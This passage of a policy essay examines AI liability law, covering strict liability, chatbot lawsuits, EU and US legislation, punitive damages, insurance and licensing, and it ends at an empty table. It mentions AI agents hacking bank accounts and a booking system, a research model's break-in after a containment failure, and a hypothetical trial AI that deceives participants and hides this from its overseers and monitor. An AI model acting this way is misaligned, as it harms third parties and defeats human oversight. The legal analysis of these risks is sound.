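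In a case of "autonomous misbehaviour", a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Under negligence, the account holders must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If the developer used every established safeguard, the account holders may get nothing. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) proposes closing this gap with Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill he helped to design. The developer would be liable if a claimant proved that the model's conduct would have been a tort had a human done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

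A product claim might also succeed here without proof of exactly what went wrong inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without looking at the underlying data. A model that robs a bank to carry out an innocent request looks similar. The abnormal-danger argument is weaker than for the escaped worm because the developer has released the model, though a developer that runs the model on its own servers has arguably kept control of it. Axios also reports a minor incident of this kind from Australia, where a user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

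In "intentional misuse", a company releases a model without properly checking how criminals might use it or adding effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. The attack on the shipping firms fits this category if the developer's screening was inadequate. The developer will argue that the criminal's decision breaks the chain of causation. Courts tend to accept that argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard for a company to claim after publishing warnings about it. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have, on policy grounds, shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and that states may differ over AI as they have over guns. The shipping firms could also argue that the missing safeguards were a design defect. A strict liability claim for abnormally dangerous activity would be very unlikely to succeed, because the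 harm came from a stranger's deliberate use of something the developer had released.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil starts from the externality described earlier, which is worst for people outside the market. A customer harmed by a model can at least switch to a competitor, but someone whose bank account is emptied by an AI agent may never have been the developer's customer.

A regulator has to decide which precautions are worth their cost, and Weil thinks the companies that train frontier models can judge this better than any agency. Liability leaves the choice to them and makes them pay for any harm that results. OpenAI's alleged delay in noticing the Hugging Face break-in suggests that developers may know their own systems poorly, but Weil's argument requires only that an agency would know less.

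Liability also scales with the risk. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so any rule will seem too lax to some of them and too strict to others. Liability doesn't require anyone to settle that disagreement beforehand. Developers pay little if the sceptics are right and models hurt few people, but a great deal if the sceptics are wrong.

This is a real advantage, but Weil overstates it, because a developer's precautions depend on its own estimate of the risk. Screening in the shipping example cuts the chance of an attack by two percentage points, which is worth 40 million dollars. A developer that expects a cut of only 0.2 points will value the screening at 4 million and won't pay the 30 million it costs. The court may make that developer pay for the mistake, but only after the attack. Weil would deal with overconfident developers by requiring insurance, so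 that an insurer with its own money at stake checks the estimate.

The last argument for strict liability over negligence is that it gives developers more reason to fund safety research. After the developer buys the screening, there is still a 1 per cent chance of a 2 billion dollar loss, or 20 million dollars of expected harm. The developer bears all of that under strict liability but none of it under negligence, because it has been careful. If 8 million dollars of research would halve the risk again, a strictly liable developer pays for it because it saves 10 million in expected liability. A developer liable only for negligence saves nothing, because a court is unlikely to call it careless for lacking a method that nobody had invented.

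Weil thinks this matters more for AI than for most technologies, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. He would still add the research subsidies mentioned earlier, because a company's rivals also benefit from its research.

### Whether negligence is enough

Defenders of negligence law can point out that it already gives developers a reason to take every known precaution that is worth its cost, including the screening in the shipping example. The standard also rises as practice improves, because once most developers use a better safeguard, a company without it looks careless even if no regulation requires it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

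Weil replies that courts ask narrow questions about care. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the model at all. There is hardly any case law on general-purpose models to test this prediction, but it is consistent with how courts treat other dangerous machines.

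The more serious objection to strict liability is that it could discourage innovation. A developer would pay for all the harm its model does but couldn't charge for all the benefits. If a model speeds up medical research, for example, many of the patients it helps will never pay the developer. Strict liability could therefore stop a project whose total benefits exceed its harms. Weil proposes rewarding such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes while still holding developers liable for the harm. But a public body would then have to decide which kinds of AI development deserve the money, which takes some of the expertise Weil doubts agencies have.

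Strict liability would at least simplify trials, because a jury wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in training a neural network. The claimant would still have to prove causation.

Ball would prefer that contracts settle who pays for most losses, and he would shield companies that use such contracts from tort claims. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate the terms and that the contracts could also provide for third parties. Current contracts give little reason for confidence in this approach. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The shipping firms had no contract with the developer at all.

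Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Weil wants legislatures, rather than courts, to set the rule before a disaster so that developers can plan around it. His proposal is therefore mostly a case for new statutes, while claimants today have to rely on negligence and product law.

### The chatbot cases

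Most of the best-known claims so far come from chatbot users and their families. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, published by the free-speech organisation FIRE, cites a tracker of nearly 100 US liability cases against AI developers.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first important ruling. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, along with Google, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the companies should be strictly liable, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In May 2025 a federal district court in Florida allowed her design-defect claim to proceed. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software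 Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the decision suggests that courts are becoming more willing to apply product law to software.

The ruling came before trial, and no jury or appeals court reviewed it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings.

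In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege a defective product and a failure to warn. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says that he used the chatbot in unforeseeable ways, broke terms of service that forbid asking it about self-harm, and had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. The claim about his earlier suicidal thoughts is a serious argument about causation, but the claim about foreseeability is weaker, because a company that forbids a use has presumably foreseen it.

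A San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One case now in that group concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. The son's estate has sued separately in federal court. In April, a judge let that suit continue, but decided only that it could proceed alongside the Adams case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

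The Adams case is closer to Weil's concern than *Garcia* or *Raine*, because she allegedly died as a result of someone else's conversations with a chatbot. The suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University also involve third parties, and they directly raise the question of intentional misuse. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also maintains that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants have since amended some of the suits, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too.

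State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. The state later asked the court to stop OpenAI training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. That order would work more like a licence condition than an award of damages. On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

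### Whether a model is a product

American courts have not settled whether software is a product under liability law. When van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed the limited case law in 2024, they found that courts most often said it was not, unless it was part of a physical object. *Garcia* points the other way. Claimants can win without an answer, as a California case against Meta and YouTube shows. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a jury found both companies negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to their platforms. The judge upheld the verdict in June, reasoning that the platform's design caused the harm, not the content on it. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will frame their claims the same way.

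That distinction will be harder to apply to chatbots. An endless feed is separate from the posts in it, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with a deluded user appears only in the words it produces. FIRE warns that broad liability for those words would lead developers to withhold useful information. It compares chatbots to a mushroom guide. Two readers needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that the guide had identified as safe, but a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. FIRE accepts that an agent which acts in the world may not deserve the same protection, so the free-speech defence should matter less in a case about hacking than in one about advice.

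Legislators could decide the matter themselves. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as products and hold their providers strictly liable. It had reached a second committee by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026).

### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble also says that information is not a product, so European courts may have to decide whether a harmful answer from an AI system is a product defect or only information, an issue similar to the one raised by the mushroom guide.

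Under the directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

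The directive is a considerable improvement on American law for the family of someone harmed by a chatbot. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and the producer of a defective product owes the victim just as much if a criminal helped cause the damage. The shipping firms would get nothing from it, because only natural persons can claim, and it excludes property used solely for professional purposes. Companies can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. A developer surprised by what its model did would probably rely on that defence, so the directive encourages new safety research less than Weil's version of strict liability would.

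The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue outside product law over careless conduct involving AI. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty caused what its AI system did, and order disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses such as the shipping firms therefore still depend on each country's law of fault.

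### The American bills

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that by October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Members of Congress and one advocacy group have proposed very different forms of liability.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from the Democratic senator Durbin and the Republican senator Hawley, would create a federal product-liability claim for AI. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced after the Hugging Face break-in. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft of October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE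 Act of 2025, by contrast, would protect developers from some claims. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

| Proposal | Standard | Defendants | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care in design and warnings; strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system, or whose developer cannot be made to answer | Any harm, including financial loss and emotional distress |
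| AI Agent Accountability Act | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage (operators); lack of reasonable safeguards against a known or knowable hacking ability (developers) | Operators and developers, with criminal as well as civil liability for developers | Damage or loss from hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Easier suits by third parties | Developers | Harm to a third party |
| RISE Act | Immunity for developers that publish set technical information, unless they were reckless or worse | None added; doctors, lawyers and other professionals remain responsible for their work | Errors when a professional uses AI to serve a client |
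| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Strict liability | Frontier developers only | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or 1 billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |

The AI LEAD Act would help the chatbot claimants most. It classes AI systems as products and includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" in its definition of a system's design, so a developer would struggle to argue that a surprising act was not part of the design. The bill is less suited to an escape during testing, because a claimant must show that the system was defective at the time of sale or distribution. The research model that OpenAI blames for most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only. The bill counts financial loss as harm, which would help the shipping firms, but its list of who may sue includes attorneys general and individuals, not companies.

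Hawley and Murphy's bill covers the Hugging Face break-in more directly, because it deals with hacking and doesn't depend on a sale. But it holds developers to a form of negligence standard, so a company with reasonable safeguards would not be liable if its agent hacked somebody anyway. The gap that Weil identified in the bank-account case would remain.

Only the Future of Life Institute's bill would adopt the rule that Calo doubts courts will reach by themselves. It declares frontier development an ultra-hazardous activity when a model causes catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. The rule would cover harm from an escaped worm, a misbehaving agent or a criminal user, if the harm was large enough. The shipping firms might qualify under either the property or the infrastructure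 trigger, and they would then not need to argue about whether the developer's screening was adequate.

The high threshold keeps small developers and ordinary accidents out of the bill and leaves existing claims in place for everything below it. Hugging Face would probably gain nothing from it. But the threshold applies to a single event or to any 12-month period, so many separate deaths could together count as a catastrophe under the bill. The bill is also strictest about the losses developers are least likely to be able to pay for.

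## Liability for disasters too large for a company to pay for

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court would award. Its victims may not be fully compensated, and it has less reason to prevent a disaster than a company that could pay in full.

Suppose a company has 10 billion dollars to lose and runs a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a 1-trillion-dollar disaster. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars. A precaution costing 100 million would halve the chance and prevent 500 million dollars of expected harm, so it is well worth the money to society. But because the company can lose only 10 billion, the precaution cuts its own expected loss by only 5 million. It won't spend 100 million to save 5 million, even under strict liability and even if it knows the risk exactly.

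The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. If a safeguard reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the company would still lose everything. Weil makes this point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, and it is why he thinks ordinary damages can't control the largest risks.

### What a trillion-dollar company can pay

Some frontier developers have far more than 10 billion dollars. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI underwriting firm, considered which of them could survive a bill for 20 billion, roughly the most he thinks private insurers would cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. Anthropic could now pay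 from its own funds. At the end of June 2026 it held 112.4 billion dollars in cash and 19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi.

Even a company worth 1 trillion dollars would struggle to pay 1 trillion dollars in damages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's value was expected to top 1 trillion dollars when it sold shares to the public. But market value is the price investors put on a company's future profits, and victims can't collect it. After a disaster, the company could try to raise money by selling new shares, but few people would pay the old price for a business that owed all its profits to claimants. Victims would also compete with other creditors. Anthropic has agreed to pay about 450 billion dollars for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under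 contracts it can't cancel. Even if victims got all of its cash and short-term investments, that would cover about 13% of a 1-trillion-dollar loss.

Market value does matter for deterrence, because shareholders would lose it in a disaster. If they have 1 trillion dollars at stake, halving a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster reduces their expected loss by 500 million, so the 100-million-dollar precaution is worth buying. If the managers consider only the 131.7 billion in cash and investments, the reduction is about 66 million and the precaution is not worth buying. A very valuable company may therefore be careful even though its victims would recover little. Market value deters less when the disaster is larger. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. Shareholders with 1 trillion at stake would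 bear only a sixteenth of a loss that size.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making a company pay for the risk of a disaster before the disaster happens. After a near miss, the company would owe punitive damages, an award above the victim's own loss. A near miss is an accident that does real harm the company can afford to pay for, in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been far worse.

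In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. Weil argues that the company was lucky, because a system with more ambitious goals might have stayed hidden until it could do much more damage.

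He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one claimant.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. It is the chance of each such disaster multiplied by its damage, as a reasonable company would have judged them when it trained or released the system.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
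- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the company's conduct.
- EP is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable injuries.

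In the drug trial, 100 participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm, so CP is 100,000 dollars and CT is 10 million dollars. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster costing 1 trillion dollars on average, so N is 2 billion dollars. EP/EA is 1 because the injuries are all alike. Each participant suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm and so receives a hundredth of N, or 20 million dollars, in addition to the 100,000 dollars for their own harm.

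This calculation is for injuries that are certain to happen. If they had only a 50 per cent chance of happening, the expected compensable harm, CT, would be 5 million dollars, although each injured participant would still lose 100,000. The award would double to 40 million each, or 4 billion in total. A company that pays 4 billion half the time pays 2 billion on average, which equals the risk it created.

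Weil undermines this when he suggests that a court could estimate CT by adding up the harm the system actually did. In the 50 per cent case, that would put CT back at 10 million and the total award at 2 billion. Because the company would pay the award only half the time, it would pay for only half the risk. A court would therefore have to estimate how likely the accident was as well as how much harm it did.

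When injuries differ, the money is divided according to their elasticities. Suppose the system was also certain to injure another 100 people through simple errors in recording doses, with the same harm of 100,000 dollars each. Precautions against such errors do little to prevent a disaster, so their elasticity is 0.2, compared with 1 for the deception, and the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about 16.7 million dollars and each victim of a dosing error about 3.3 million, and the total would still be 2 billion.

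### Limits on what courts can award

American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The constitutional right to due process also makes them reluctant to approve an award many times larger than the compensatory damages. Weil's award of 20 million dollars is 200 times the participant's loss. He acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened.

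Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts are unlikely to make these changes. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, and courts didn't adopt that idea either. Weil would therefore turn to legislatures, as he would for strict liability. A state statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and the advance warning it gives might address part of the due-process concern. The Supreme Court could still object to the size of the awards.

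### What a jury would have to estimate

A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts test the system for specific ways it could cause a disaster. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, and the chance that the system would do it if capable. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a system could cause a $1 trillion blackout, and a 2 per cent chance that it would do so if able, the combined chance is 0.2 per cent and the expected harm is $2 billion. The experts would then add up the expected harm from everything they tested, and the total would be a minimum because they might have missed some dangers.

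The accident can help the experts decide which routes to examine. But Weil says it shouldn't raise their estimates of how likely those routes were, because the company didn't know about the accident when it made its decision.

Small disagreements about probability would have large effects. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.002 per cent, each participant in the drug trial should get either 20 million dollars or 200,000. Weil replies that regulators would have to estimate the same risk, earlier and with less information, and also decide what to do about it. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation for this reason. He also argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, since companies respond to the award they expect on average. This is less convincing, because bankruptcy limits how much a company pays. A company with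 10 billion dollars pays the same whether a jury awards 10 billion or 50 billion, so awards that are too high can't fully make up for those that are too low.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such erratic awards would make companies more careful, because companies might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures.

### Disasters without a warning

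The remedy also depends on near misses. Weil argues that they needn't be common, and that in principle none has to happen, as long as companies think one is likely enough to come before a disaster. But the formula makes this condition demanding. The company at the start of this section created 1 billion dollars of expected harm. If there were a 50 per cent chance of a near miss, the punitive damages would be 2 billion, which the company could pay. At 10 per cent they would be 10 billion, which is everything it has. At 1 per cent they would be 100 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

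Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly if AI company leaders expected near misses to be rare. Near misses could be rare if a dangerous system behaved well until it could succeed. He expects some systems to reveal themselves earlier, either because they have narrow goals, as in the drug trial, or because they try something ambitious and fail. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this view. Weil points out that it involved weakened safeguards and a containment failure, which would also play a part in the gravest scenarios. But one incident doesn't show that a warning would precede most disasters.

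A company might also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger, for instance by training a system out of the kinds of deception that customers notice. The formula partly guards against this. If the company cuts the chance of injuries in the drug trial from 50 to 25 per cent, the total punitive award rises from 4 billion dollars to 8 billion, and the expected payment stays at 2 billion. The company can reduce that payment only by reducing the risk of disaster, unless it eliminates near misses or makes them so rare that it couldn't pay the award.

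Weil recognises this danger and wants courts to give heavy weight to how closely an accident is linked to the disaster. The deceived participants would then receive more than the victims of dosing errors. But the formula compares each injury only with the average, so this weighting doesn't change the total. If every visible accident were only weakly linked to the disaster, the company would still owe all of N, and preventing those accidents would do little to prevent the disaster.

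### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. The state would set the amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would base premiums on a model's training compute, its safety test results and how widely the developer deploys it. They could also make cover conditional on the developer fixing any weaknesses they found. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would lead to a new assessment.

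Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, caution that insurance won't make companies bear the cost of their risks unless the law makes them liable. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. Trout describes insurers that overcame this by auditing their customers and enforcing safety codes, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. He would limit compulsory cover to catastrophes and have the few large developers share a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary.

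The main difficulty is the size of the losses. If the company with 10 billion dollars bought 20 billion of cover, it and its insurer would have 30 billion at stake. Halving the chance of disaster would then save them 15 million dollars instead of 5 million, but the precaution would still cost 100 million. Even 20 billion of cover may be optimistic, since Weil told Filan that current policies tend to stop at around 10 billion. Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about 1.1 trillion dollars, so a 1-trillion-dollar disaster would use up nearly all of it.

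Weil agrees that premiums would hardly reflect the most extreme risks. He would leave those risks to public oversight, and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, mostly reduce the risk of disaster too. This is plausible for a system that escapes during testing, but less so for one that causes no trouble in ordinary use.

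### What insurers offer in 2026

The existing market is much smaller than Weil's proposal would need. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers still don't mention AI in their policies. Those policies may therefore cover AI failures by default. Trout notes that courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to state what they exclude.

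Many insurers now exclude AI risks from their liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Of the other two, one applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the other only to the separate cover for products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", which applies to claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

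Other firms sell cover for the risks these policies exclude. In January, Armilla AI (2026) began offering up to 25 million dollars of cover per customer, backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, for losses such as those from AI errors and AI agent failures. In February, it and the insurer Chaucer launched a package with at least 25 million dollars of AI cover and a separate 10 million for cyber losses (Chaucer and Armilla AI, *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, 2026). Neither announcement gives a price. Another insurer, Cowbell, plans to sell a policy from January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

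These limits may be enough for a business whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but 25 million dollars is just over 1 per cent of the shipping firms' 2-billion-dollar loss in the earlier example. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, summarising Financial Times reporting in October 2025, put OpenAI's cover at about 300 million dollars, which is 15 per cent of the same loss. A year later, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

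Major insurers worry about a lack of data and correlated losses, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. House fires mostly happen separately, so the premiums from many houses can pay for the few that burn. But a fault in one widely used AI model could affect thousands of insured businesses on the same day. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

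Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose raising money outside the insurance industry through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment from the developer. If a specified AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and estimate that investors would demand a yearly return of 10 to 14 per cent. At that rate, five developers paying 10 million dollars a year each could buy 350 to 500 million dollars of cover. They think the market could grow to 3 to 5 billion dollars within years, which would cover at most 0.5 per cent of a 1-trillion-dollar loss.

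### A state insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure the risks that private insurers can't. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The company at the start of this section would pay 1 billion dollars for its 0.1 per cent chance of a 1-trillion-dollar disaster. Halving the chance would cut the fee by 500 million dollars, so the 100-million-dollar precaution would be worth buying. Because the company pays beforehand, a later bankruptcy doesn't weaken the incentive, and the scheme doesn't depend on near misses. No government could compensate anyone for human extinction, but Trout points out that the fee would still work as a tax on the risk.

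The scheme needs a price for each risk, so it has to overcome Weil's objection to taxing AI risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them for honest answers. Each expert would estimate a risk and predict the others' answers, and would earn more for giving an answer that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, experts earn most by being honest if they expect most of the others to be honest too. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

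The fee would encourage care only if it reflected how careful each developer was. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. If the government considered nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same fee for models trained with the same computing power. To avoid this, the government would have to set fees individually, as Trout suggests it could, and the experts surveyed would need to know a good deal about each company's precautions.

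Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many separate contributors. Like the research subsidies Weil favours, this would fill a gap that liability leaves.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States already has a similar scheme for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor operators strictly liable for accidents and combines private insurance with public support, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains. In 2024 the first layer was $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the licensed reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across 95 reactors. Liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for any further damage.

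Liability gives an operator no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because all of them pay for an accident at any one. The government also used to charge operators for indemnity, at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output. Trout concludes that these fees can't have encouraged any precaution except designing a smaller plant.

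Weil opposes using the Act as a model for AI. He argues that capped liability can make sense for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, and strict rules can prevent accidents that capped liability doesn't deter. No such rules exist for highly capable AI systems, so he wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the largest losses. He thinks the Act suits a system meant mainly to compensate victims, whereas AI liability should mainly aim to prevent disasters.

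By 2026 he was nevertheless suggesting that AI governance borrow the Act's second layer, so that every frontier developer would pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. This would help less than it does in the nuclear industry because there are few frontier developers. Five companies with $10 billion each could together pay $50 billion, or 5% of a $1 trillion loss.

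## The case for state licences

In the United States, companies that run nuclear reactors would share the cost of an accident, and they also need a federal licence to operate. Supporters of licensing want something similar for frontier models, so that a public authority can try to prevent a disaster that no company could pay for.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this position. It describes three problems: dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and models spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, powers to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements so that officials know what developers are building. The enforcement powers might include requiring a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one.

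### Why proof should come before release

The argument starts from irreversible harms. A court can make a developer repay a bank, but it can't bring back people who died in an engineered epidemic. People can accept this premise without believing that AI will end humanity. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants safety rules before an incident, called talk of extinction "over the top" in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, but he worries about swarms of AI agents taking over a banking system, a water system or a hospital.

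Dangerous abilities can also appear without warning. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, points out that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after they have released a model. Sometimes they find them before release. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and CSIS notes that the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. But the restriction was Anthropic's own decision, and a less cautious company might have sold the model to everyone.

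The last premise is that models spread, because nobody can recall published weights and thieves can copy weights that a developer meant to keep private. This premise is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can close an attacker's account, though the attack may be over by then.

Together these premises are a good reason to check a model before release, but they don't yet show that the developer should have to prove it safe. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was for the 2025 models that might have helped novices make biological weapons. A developer could release such a model unchanged if the government had to prove the danger, but a developer that had to prove safety would need to add safeguards first, as the companies behind those models chose to do, or withhold it. The developer can produce the evidence more easily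 because it has the model and the training records, and Smith notes that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning.

Licensing also delays harmless models. Suppose an authority reviews 100 models, one of which would otherwise cause a disaster costing 50 billion dollars. If the delay from each review costs 200 million dollars in benefits, the reviews cost 20 billion in total. Reviews with a 50 per cent chance of catching the dangerous model prevent 25 billion dollars of expected harm, so they are worth having. If the chance is only a third, they prevent about 17 billion, which is less than they cost. The case for licensing therefore depends on the quality of the tests as much as on the size of the disaster, and it is much weaker for ordinary AI products, which are unlikely to cause a disaster.

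### Six steps from disclosure to a licence

Many rules that people call licensing give the authority no power to stop anything. The table runs from the weakest requirement to the strongest.

| Step | What the developer must do | What the authority can refuse | AI law adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
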